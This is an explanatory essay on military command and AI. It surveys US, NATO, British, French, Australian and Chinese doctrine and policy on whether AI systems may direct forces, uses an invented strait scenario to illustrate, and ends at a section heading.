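# Why no major military doctrine lets AI command forces autonomously

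## What is military command, and what would it mean for an AI to hold it?

Military command is the lawful authority of a designated person to direct armed forces, together with responsibility for what those forces do. AI software already helps headquarters staff find targets and draft plans, but no major military has a published doctrine in force that gives such software the authority to command. People disagree about whether militaries withhold that authority for good reasons or merely out of habit. The debate is hard to follow without some vocabulary, because several of its key terms are ordinary words with specialized meanings.

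### The person in the definition

Officers usually pair command with control and call the two C2. Command means deciding what forces are to do and answering for the decision. Control means monitoring and adjusting forces to keep them in line with that decision, such as by checking that a convoy sailed on time or moving a patrol aircraft to cover a gap. Software can take over parts of control without holding command.

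Australian doctrine breaks command down further, into five elements. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a study of how soldiers and robots might work together, quotes the list. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and does the deciding and leading. The list is useful because a machine might have some of these elements and lack others. An engineer can build software that makes decisions, perhaps good ones, but can't build in accountability the same way, because it depends on what other people can demand of the commander afterwards.

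The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines command as authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates" by virtue of rank or posting. It defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by "a properly designated commander". Entries for particular posts use the word officer; for example, a Navy officer commands an amphibious task force. NATO's wording is much the same. In *Mapping of C2* (2020), the NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of excellence for command and control, reported only one commonly agreed definition of command and control, which covers the "authority, responsibilities and activities of military commanders" in directing forces and carrying out orders. That definition dated from 2017 and appeared in a glossary for communication systems. The centre thought it remarkable that no doctrine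 had yet spread it.

These wordings all start from a commander who is someone with a rank or an appointment. That excludes an AI commander by definition, without an explicit ban on machines or any argument for one.

That settles very little, because dictionaries record usage, and usage follows practice. The US Department of Defense tests a new term partly by asking whether it reflects capabilities and practices that already exist. NATO (2021) warns that the definitions in its main glossary "do not establish or modify NATO policy and doctrine". "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations, and nobody treats the old meaning as an argument against the machine. If armed forces ought to keep AI out of command, the reasons must come from something other than the word's definition.

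Military doctrine has less force than outsiders tend to assume. It consists of officially approved principles for how a military fights, and commanders use it as guidance. The preface to the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) calls doctrine authoritative and adds that it "requires judgement in application". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the page for their *Joint Publications Capstone Series*, describe joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as "paramount in all situations". Policy has more force because it assigns tasks and gives directions, and American doctrinal terms may not conflict with it. Law binds even the people who write policy, and the treaties on the conduct of war require armed forces to have a responsible commander. Doctrine that doesn't mention AI commanders therefore neither forbids nor permits them, and policy or law may already rule them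 out.

Advice of this kind also assumes the reader knows when to depart from it, so software that followed every page of a doctrine manual to the letter would not be using the manual as intended.

### Three levels of war and one strait

Militaries sort decisions by level. The tactical level covers particular fights, such as one between a frigate and an attack boat. At the operational level, commanders arrange many fights and movements into a campaign. Decisions at the strategic level tie force to political aims, and include whether to fight, for what, how far to escalate and when to stop. A national addition in the British edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) describes war as "a fundamentally human and political activity". The politics is most apparent at the strategic level.

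An invented case makes this easier to see, and it will serve for the later arguments too. A government orders its fleet to keep a strait open to merchant ships without starting a wider war. The state on the far shore has mines, fast attack boats and missile batteries along its coast, with its mainland behind them. The order is one sentence long. These are some of the decisions that it brings with it, with rough guesses at the time available:

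| Decision | Time available | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile heading for a frigate | Seconds | Tactical |
| Fire on a fast boat closing on a tanker | A minute or two | Tactical |
| Choose which merchant ships to escort and where to station the escorts | Hours | Operational |
| Send minesweepers into waters that the other state claims | Hours to days | Operational, but the government will want a say |
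| Set the rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom ships may use force | Days, ideally before the fleet sails | Strategic in the outer limits, operational in the detail |
| Strike the missile batteries on the mainland | Hours to days | Strategic |
| Accept a ceasefire that leaves the mines half cleared | Days | Strategic |

The type of weapon does not determine the level. A ship might use the same type of missile to sink an attack boat at sea or to hit a battery on the mainland, but hitting the battery risks breaking the government's condition that no wider war should start.

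A decision at one level can also have effects at another. A young officer who fires on a fast boat, and learns afterwards that it carried fishermen, has made a tactical decision that may have strategic consequences. Rules of engagement exist partly to convey the government's judgement about escalation to officers making such decisions.

The uses of AI vary along the same scale. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* lists target recognition and merging sensor data at the tactical level, force allocation and wargaming at the operational level, and intelligence analysis and long-range scenarios at the strategic level, where finding patterns matters more than speed. This fits the table, where the decisions that benefit most from a machine's speed are at the top and those that could start or end a war are mostly at the bottom.

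### Intent and delegation

No admiral could make every decision in a fleet, so commanders usually give subordinates a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, called the commander's intent. The US Department of Defense says subordinates can act on it "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

Mission command builds on that idea. The superior sets the purpose and leaves the method to the subordinate, which NATO condenses to "centralized intent and decentralized execution". The practice goes back to nineteenth-century Prussia, where armies had become too fast and too spread out for one man to direct a battle from the centre. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) recounts Helmuth von Moltke the Elder's view that field commanders should work from general directives and think for themselves. The paper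 also raises the concern that technology now encourages centralized control. A leader who can watch the strait live from the capital may be tempted to direct individual ships, bypassing the headquarters in between.

Suppose the admiral's intent is that merchant ships pass safely and that the other side always keeps a way to back down. A captain who has lost radio contact and runs into a minefield can reroute the convoy without asking. The captain also knows not to shell the harbour the minelayers came from, though no order mentioned it. Much of mission command consists of such judgments about what orders leave out. John Boyd, an American air force colonel and theorist quoted at length in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, compared mission command to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and gets wide freedom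 over the means. He said the secret of the German system was "what's unstated or not communicated to one another".

The legal and organisational side of this is delegation, in which a superior gives a subordinate authority to decide but stays responsible for the outcome. Navies do this routinely. In American terminology, the officer in tactical command may hand some or all of a naval force's offensive and defensive functions to a "composite warfare commander". But the officers who run the large American combatant commands hold a power to organise forces and designate objectives that, according to the US Department of Defense, "cannot be delegated".

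A superior who delegates a task remains responsible for it. Otherwise, an admiral could escape blame by issuing orders, and the government would have nobody to question about the fleet as a whole. The admiral also chose the subordinate and set the limits. A captain who accepts the task becomes answerable for it too, whereas delegating it to software makes nobody else answerable.

Hepworth and colleagues think that mission command can still extend to machines. They assess machines against each of its principles, drawing on an earlier assessment of the US Army's version. Machines meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance, since software can quantify a risk and act. They fail on mutual trust because a machine cannot trust in return. On shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, the verdict is "Yes and No", depending on the task and the setting.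 Hepworth and colleagues then propose "meaningful human command", which would let a machine use its own judgement within a human commander's intent, much as a junior officer does. They argue that a person would still be responsible, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the machine's deployment.

The proposal is serious, and it keeps a human at the top. Its weak point, as the harbour case shows, is that a machine subordinate would have to respect limits the admiral never wrote down. The four principles marked "Yes and No" are among those that bear most closely on that ability.

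### A ladder of delegation

Arguments about military AI often go wrong because the two sides have different systems in mind. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that people should avoid the umbrella term where they can, because a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. For questions of command, it is most useful to sort systems by what they leave for a person to do.

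| What the software does | What remains for a person | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Working out the options and deciding | It flags a fishing boat that has stopped where fishing boats do not stop |
| Recommends | Choosing, and starting any action | It ranks several escort plans |
| Acts unless vetoed | Watching, and stopping it if need be | It announces that it will shoot down a missile in five seconds |
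| Acts within set limits | Setting the limits beforehand | It shoots at any incoming missile in a marked box of sea until dawn |
| Sets objectives | Appointing it, and perhaps dismissing it | It concludes that the coastal batteries must go and orders ships to destroy them |

On the two lowest rungs, a person is "in the loop", which means that nothing happens until someone starts it. Software on these rungs is called a decision-support system. Wood and colleagues date such systems to the 1970s and explain them through Boyd's account of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software helps with observing and orienting by turning raw intelligence into a picture of the situation. It then generates and ranks options for the person who decides.

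A person is "on the loop" when software acts unless that person vetoes it. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up the rest of Boyd's cycle, while the decision phase still needs a human in this supervisory role. A veto is useful only if the person has time to use it. Hepworth and colleagues, summarising earlier work on human control of weapons, list enough time for operators to understand the incoming information and decide as one of its conditions. Five seconds on a crowded bridge may not be enough, in which case the system belongs one level higher in autonomy.

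A single ship can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that autonomy in one function does not make the whole system autonomous. They would give software more latitude in sorting intelligence but require immediate human approval before it designates or engages a target. A frigate's missile defence might therefore run by itself while its attack weapons fire only on a human order.

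An autonomous weapon belongs in the upper middle of the ladder. Hepworth and colleagues quote the usual definition, from the 2023 version of the American policy Directive 3000.09, which describes a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Someone has still decided to fight, where to do it and what the weapon is for. An AI commander in the full sense is on the top rung, where the software makes those decisions itself.

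A commander also differs from a weapon in directing others, whereas a weapon, however autonomous, directs only itself. Software that moved frigates around within an area set by an admiral, and decided when to send them against attack boats, would act within set limits, just as the missile defence does, but it would be giving orders to ships with crews on board. That counts as autonomous command, which covers any arrangement in which an AI system sets objectives for forces or orders them into action without a person deciding each order. The difference seems to matter to the people who would receive the orders. In a study by Lushenko and Sparrow, cited by Hepworth and colleagues, American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where the machine gave direction.

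The top rung covers two different jobs. Admirals routinely set objectives under orders from a government, and an AI admiral would do the same. It would receive the order about the strait and work out what the fleet had to achieve. An AI in the government's place would write that order, so it would have to judge whether an open strait was worth the risk of a war.

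## What do American and allied doctrines say about AI and command?

None of the main American texts mentions an AI commander. The relevant rules come from documents on weapons, targeting and procurement. A presidential memorandum has the most authority, followed by a Pentagon directive and then doctrine. Congress could override all of them with a statute, and several members worked on one in 2026.

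### A succession of individuals

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, is mostly about adopting AI quickly for national security. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to put the most advanced commercial models into use without delay and to draw on several suppliers. Near the end, it defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass towards a lawful objective.

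In ordinary legal English, "individual" means a human being, so a chain of command defined as a series of individuals can't include software. An AI admiral placed between the government and the captains in the strait would break that chain. Of the American texts, this definition comes closest to a rule against AI command.

It is still only a definition, and the memorandum does not list things that AI may not do in a headquarters. It instructs the Pentagon only that new policy on autonomous weapons should bring in AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Software that drafted every order for a tired admiral to sign would formally meet that requirement, because each order would carry an individual's name.

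The drafters may also have been more worried about suppliers than about machines. The White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or alter it without the government's knowledge. The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over contract limits on military use. On that reading, the aim was to stop a vendor from overruling officers, and the wording excludes software from the chain of command only as a side effect. The exclusion holds whatever the aim was, but a future drafter might see little at stake in changing it.

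Trump's memorandum itself replaced an earlier one, National Security Memorandum-25, and the next president can replace his just as easily.

### What Directive 3000.09 governs

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is older (2012) and better known. The version reissued in January 2023, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), chiefly requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

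That rule covers how weapons are built and doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself can satisfy it if people used their judgement in deciding whether, where and for how long to switch the weapon on. The weapon has to finish its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

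Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, assumes that commanders are human. It places duties of care on the "persons" who authorize, direct or operate these weapons, and its statement of policy has no provision for anything other than a person directing them.

Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the word "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, said at its release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

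The directive requires a review of new autonomous weapons instead of banning them. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before it is fielded, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Congress already has some oversight of this process. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive to the defence committees, including the weapon concerned, the reasons and the expected duration.

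The review has exemptions, and many autonomous systems fall outside the directive altogether. In the strait, the lines would run roughly as follows:

| System in the strait | Does the directive cover it? | Must senior officials approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence on a crewed frigate, with an operator supervising | Yes | No, because local defence of this kind is exempt |
| Drone boat that hunts and attacks fast boats by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
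| Unarmed drone that searches for mines | No | No |
| Software that ranks escort plans | No, because it is not a weapon | No |
| Software that orders crewed frigates to attack | Probably not, because people still fire the weapons | Probably not |

The bottom row matters most because it describes autonomous command. The directive probably would not cover software that commands forces, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that sent a flotilla into battle might therefore need none of the six approvals from four senior officials that a drone boat with a machine gun would need, although other policies could still apply.

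*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, proposes closing part of this gap by treating the "AI-enabled kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. The term refers to the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. Under that definition, the Pentagon would have to review a program that picked which coastal battery to hit, but not one that decided which frigates should escort which tankers, even though that program would also be directing forces.

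Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive can't require that, because it has a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human input, but the statement may well describe current practice. The official was more accurate in adding that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

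### The missing update

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 text as the department's rule on human judgement, and no report of a newer version had turned up by early December. This is weak evidence that no newer version exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine the same year without telling the public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version that outsiders can discuss with confidence.

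Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision to the 2023 directive that sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego (2026) credited the directive with rigorous procedures to keep weapons within geographic limits and to let people stop them. Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust is reasonable, because an officer has little use for a weapon that may attack the wrong ship. But putting reliability first does less to protect the principle that people should be in charge, because a perfectly reliable machine would meet that standard.

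The rules below the directive are even softer. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on how well projects followed it. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed ten officials about ten of more than 300 projects, including tools for identifying targets and for improving tactical decisions. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once forces were using it.

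Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." The office that helps teach the tenets had authority to hire ten people and had filled three posts by February.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and in June the newest public edition was still the one from 2018. Outsiders know about the new edition because Bloomberg News reviewed it and published a report, which NDTV carried.

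The revision includes a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the Joint Staff, a human currently starts each action, but the chapter foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that the speed of future war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Much of the rest is more cautious. According to the report on NDTV, the drafters warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but don't provide any. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. Whatever tools a headquarters uses, commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement.

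The chapter is a forecast, so the phrase "completely autonomous" is weaker evidence than it might seem against the claim that no major military's doctrine lets AI command forces. An officer who let software launch strikes on its own in the summer of 2026 could not have defended the decision by citing a sentence about what future war may require.

The forecast also concerns a fairly limited kind of authority. A supervised system starts actions unless the person monitoring it vetoes them. A completely autonomous targeting system would most likely act within limits set by people. Neither would have to set objectives for the fleet. An admiral's objectives are roughly priorities, effects and timing, and the doctrine leaves all three to the commander.

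However, targeting and command can overlap. Suppose the admiral has approved a list of coastal batteries. Software picks one from the list and sends a strike order to a crewed destroyer while a staff officer watches on a screen. No person decided on that particular order, so this is a limited form of autonomous command. The phrase about AI that "initiates actions" is broad enough to cover this. American doctrine does not authorise it, but the people who write the doctrine now expect something like it.

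The Pentagon's public statements give a different impression. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the April text, which describes the future rather than current practice, but the official's statement does not indicate how the doctrine is changing.

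The claim about AI command covers only published doctrine, and the Pentagon didn't publish this. The claim becomes easier to defend but less informative when more of the relevant doctrine is unpublished.

### Two defence bills

Congress sets much of American military policy through an annual defence authorization act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. Two leading Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced most of the framework's language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9.

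The directive requires designers to make human judgement possible. The Senate draft, as Liang describes it, reuses the directive's wording but would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

The committee's draft suggests some of what those phrases might mean. It would require that a person be able to supervise the system, intervene in it or shut it down, with a fail-safe that allows manual control. The system would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it chose its targets. The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It gives an important role in testing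 to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The framework isn't hostile to military AI. In the same draft the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

The bill's most interesting clause for command, as reported by NOTUS, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates appropriate levels of human judgement. Planning attacks is a headquarters' job, so the clause covers work that the directive does not. The bill doesn't specify what the judgement would consist of. An admiral who spent an hour reading an AI's plan and arguing with it would surely comply, but it is legally unclear whether one who approved it after a glance would.

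Small Wars Journal read part of Senator Mark Kelly's proposed framework as a ban on removing people from the kill chain, which would override the president's order. That reading seems too strong for the text Liang sets out, which would allow a system to act by itself if a person supervised it and could stop it. The bill would make it hard to build an AI commander that nobody could remove, but it would not clearly rule out one under human supervision.

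The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June, the day Trump signed his memorandum. Liang reports that the House version instructs the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same concerns in mind, but is less detailed and defers more to the department. The versions differ largely over who decides what human judgement requires.

Neither version had become law by the last reports. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026. Two weeks later, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had very little time left to negotiate and pass a joint text. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the year's military spending to "get resolved at the same time", which tied the safeguards to the argument about money. If the bill slips into the new Congress, the safeguards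 may have a supporter chairing the Senate committee, since Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line for the post.

Horowitz was relaxed about the directive but thought Congress could make a real difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law. That would make the role harder to remove, since a secretary can replace a directive by signing a new one, but repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers.

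### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. "Command" here means a large military organisation under a senior officer, as in US Space Command, and "autonomous" refers to the equipment. The name therefore doesn't conflict with the Pentagon's doctrine, which does not allow AI to command forces autonomously.

Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026 and set up a team, Project Agincourt, to carry it out. Vincent (2026) obtained the team's schedule and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander, a four-star officer, by 7 January 2027 and to begin initial operations at the headquarters by 1 October. The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to bring together drone programmes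 now scattered across the armed forces.

The Senate committee's bill provides for a similar body, which would train units, develop doctrine and employ its systems "through other combatant commands". In the strait, such an organisation would supply the drone boats, the people to maintain them and the manual for using them, but the admiral would still decide where they went.

The new headquarters may not open on time, and sources disagree on whether Congress must approve it. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorization by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* cites an existing law that lets the president create such a command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did for Space Command in 2019. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation, and the Senate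 would have to confirm the commander. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggested that support for the new command in the defence bill was shaky.

The organisation could still influence AI command indirectly. If it follows the Senate's design, it will write doctrine for autonomous systems, and its officers' careers will depend on those systems. These officers may be more willing than others to let software direct forces, though they will also see more of its failures.

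### NATO, Britain, France and Australia

NATO's main glossary defines command as the authority of an individual member of the armed forces, much as NSPM-11 forms the American chain of command from individuals. Under the alliance's planning doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2019), staff officers develop, analyse and compare possible courses of action. The commander chooses among them in a separate step. Software could do most of the staff's work without a change to the doctrine, but the commander would still make the choice.

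In 2021, NATO also adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, one of which calls for clear human responsibility. They apply to AI in general, so they cover the planning software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. They are also very broad, and NATO leaves each member to apply them to its own forces.

Britain turned principles of this kind into working rules with *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a Ministry of Defence directive known as JSP 936 that covers AI across the department, from research to use. The policy behind it, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It allows people to provide this in advance by setting the weapon's operating limits, so the frigate's missile defence could meet that standard.

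The British position may be shifting. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg story, briefly mentions a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This is weak, second-hand evidence, and even if the report is accurate, choosing targets is a narrower power than commanding a force.

The French have objected most directly on grounds of command. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command. The committee would accept weapons with some autonomous functions under a commander's control, but not machines that could alter their own rules of operation beyond set limits without any assessment by the command. Such machines are much closer to an AI that sets its own objectives than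 to a missile that picks out a ship. The committee only advises the minister, so its opinion isn't doctrine, but it is unusual in giving a reason to keep machines out of the chain of command.

At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, Australian officials described control over the use of force as a system of law, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. On that view, the person who approves a strike is one of many people exercising control, so removing that person would not by itself hand command to a machine.

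## What do Chinese and Russian military writings say about AI and command?

Chinese military writers discuss AI in command more directly than the American texts do. Many expect software to take over much of a headquarters' work, but writers in China's main military newspaper have maintained for years that the final decision belongs to a human commander. It is hard to tell how closely these articles reflect official doctrine, because China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), do not publish their combat regulations. Outsiders have to rely on white papers, speeches, newspaper articles and journal essays.

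### Intelligentized warfare

The Chinese term for war built around AI is "intelligentized warfare". Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine, traces its first official use to the 2019 defence white paper. According to the white paper, war was moving quickly towards an "informationized" form and the intelligentized form was starting to appear. Informationized war resembles what American officers call network-centric warfare, in which sensors, headquarters and weapons share data. In 2020 the Communist Party's leadership told the PLA to pursue mechanization, informationization and intelligentization together, so it is modernising and networking its equipment while adding AI.

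No Chinese law or white paper defines "intelligentized warfare", but a widely used definition comes from Li Minghai, a senior colonel who teaches at China's National Defence University. He describes it as an integrated war fought on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "cognitive" domains, with intelligent weapons and matching tactics supported by an internet of things. He does not specify who commands.

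Arguments for AI in command usually start from speed. A writer in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, estimated in 2021 that Boyd's decision cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, in Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could strike a target almost as soon as they found it. The writer said decisions based only on a commander's experience had become "dull and slow". These figures seem to measure how fast forces found and hit targets, so they are little help in judging how fast anyone should decide to widen a war.

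Chinese writers expect AI's role to grow in phases. In the first, according to NDU Press's (2025) summary of their articles, AI improves human decisions. For example, a commander planning an operation might ask a language model about similar wars in history. The later phases can go much further. In China Military Online's *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November 2026 article on how combat systems evolve, three PLA Daily contributors want headquarters to spend less effort sending orders and more writing rules on when to engage, who may decide what, and how units cooperate. Large numbers of "micro decision centres" would then sense, judge, decide and act by themselves.

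The admiral in the strait would write rules for a hundred drone boats and let each boat choose its own moves. This is the level of autonomy at which software acts within set limits. The three contributors expect people to move from approving each step to supervising, and say the system may eventually run with people out of the loop. Even then, they say, a human would design the rules and be the "final arbiter". They also think more autonomous systems need more human constraint, and they would send decisions to a person whenever the software had low confidence in its answer.

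A person outside the loop can write rules beforehand and punish or repair afterwards, but can't intervene while a machine is making a decision.

### How much each kind of text proves

| Text | Who stands behind it | What it shows about AI command |
|---|---|---|
| Defence white paper | The government | China expects AI to change war |
| Leaders' speeches and diplomatic papers | The government and the Party | China publicly favours human control of AI |
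| PLA Daily article | A named writer, with the military's permission | The view is one the military is content to print |
| Essay in a military journal | An individual officer or scholar | The idea is open to discussion |
| Operational regulations | The PLA | Unknown, because the PLA keeps them secret |

The official texts are the most authoritative and the vaguest about command. At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping, who leads the Party, the state and the armed forces, called for AI to always remain under human control. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (魏, 周 and colleagues, 2026), which covers his call, concerns AI in society generally. China's position paper on military AI, presented at United Nations weapons talks in 2021, deals more directly with war and calls for weapon systems to stay under human control. Xi and President Joe Biden also endorsed human control over the use of nuclear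 weapons in November 2024 (Báo Mới, *Để AI không vượt 'lằn ranh đỏ' chiến tranh*).

Chinese officials say the same to foreign officers. Before the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, 谢, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026) that participants in earlier years had agreed to keep technical progress under human control. At the forum in September 2026, Defence Minister Dong Jun urged states to consult each other on AI and assess its risks more thoroughly, according to Vedomosti's *Министр обороны Китая призвал страны усилить контроль над ИИ* (2026). A government could honour all these statements and still let software send orders to ships under human supervision.

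China therefore fits the claim that no major military's published doctrine lets AI command forces, but partly because it publishes so little doctrine.

### A count of newspaper articles

The best evidence on what the PLA permits its writers to say comes from *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), by Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and found about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then searched these for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to find articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

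| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The affirmations grew faster than the coverage of AI, so enthusiasm for the technology did not displace them. Still, about 94 per cent of the AI articles in 2025 contained no such statement, though most of those had no reason to discuss command. Articles that linked AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, which accounts for most of the rise in affirmations. An article on AI and command was perhaps slightly more likely to contain the affirmation in 2025 than in 2018, so the emphasis on it appears to have stayed steady.

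Lim cautions that his counts measure how often certain phrases appear, not what each writer meant, because neither he nor a trained classifier sorted the articles individually. The search might also pick up descriptions of other countries. For example, *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, an October 2026 China Military Online article by two writers from the National Defence University, reports that many armies are building systems in which AI assists and humans make the final decision. This describes foreign practice, but the same wording could appear in a statement of Chinese policy.

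PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces, and prints nothing without authorization. Its articles show a position that the PLA has repeatedly approved and has not withdrawn, though they can't show what officers privately believe. Lim also found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI. That finding matters more than the exact percentages, because the newspaper would be an obvious place for the PLA to start preparing its officers for AI commanders.

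### Responsibility and the fog of war

The reason Lim found most often is responsibility. A 2025 article argues that AI cannot settle who holds authority and responsibility in command, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war. The summary of PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), published in December, also assigns value judgements and insight into the nature of war to people, and leaves calculation, pattern recognition and handling large volumes of data to algorithms.

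The argument about responsibility also has a practical version. The contributors who proposed micro decision centres point out that when an opaque system goes wrong, investigators may be unable to find the cause quickly or establish who was responsible. The National Defence University writers want human review and a traceable chain of responsibility to develop alongside automated damage assessment, because software that misjudges a strike spreads the error at machine speed. Making systems easier to inspect weakens these practical objections, but not the claim that a machine can't bear responsibility at all.

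A second group of arguments concerns uncertainty. In *辩证看待精确指挥*, an essay on "precise command", 朱 and 蔡 (2026) doubt that better sensors will make war transparent. They argue that too much information and an enemy's countermeasures can create new uncertainty, so commanders still have to practise deciding on incomplete evidence. They also warn that detailed control from above can stifle subordinates' initiative. According to the summary of PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), technology has moved uncertainty into less visible parts of the chain of command without removing it. For example, an admiral looking at a clear digital map of a strait may not know which symbols are guesses.

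This is a good reason to doubt a machine's output, but it doesn't by itself justify human command, since people misread the same map. An article from December 31, 2024, which The Week (2025) reported, calls human autonomy and creativity indispensable on the battlefield. That would support human command if people handle the unexpected better than software, but whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may change.

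The danger appears greatest at the strategic level. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) imagined AI taking over work from tactics up to strategic decisions while human supervision faded. Faster decisions on one side would leave the other less time to respond and give both more reason to strike first. The writer compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and expected great powers to take such risks anyway, because none would dare to fall behind.

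### The Party and the laboratory commander

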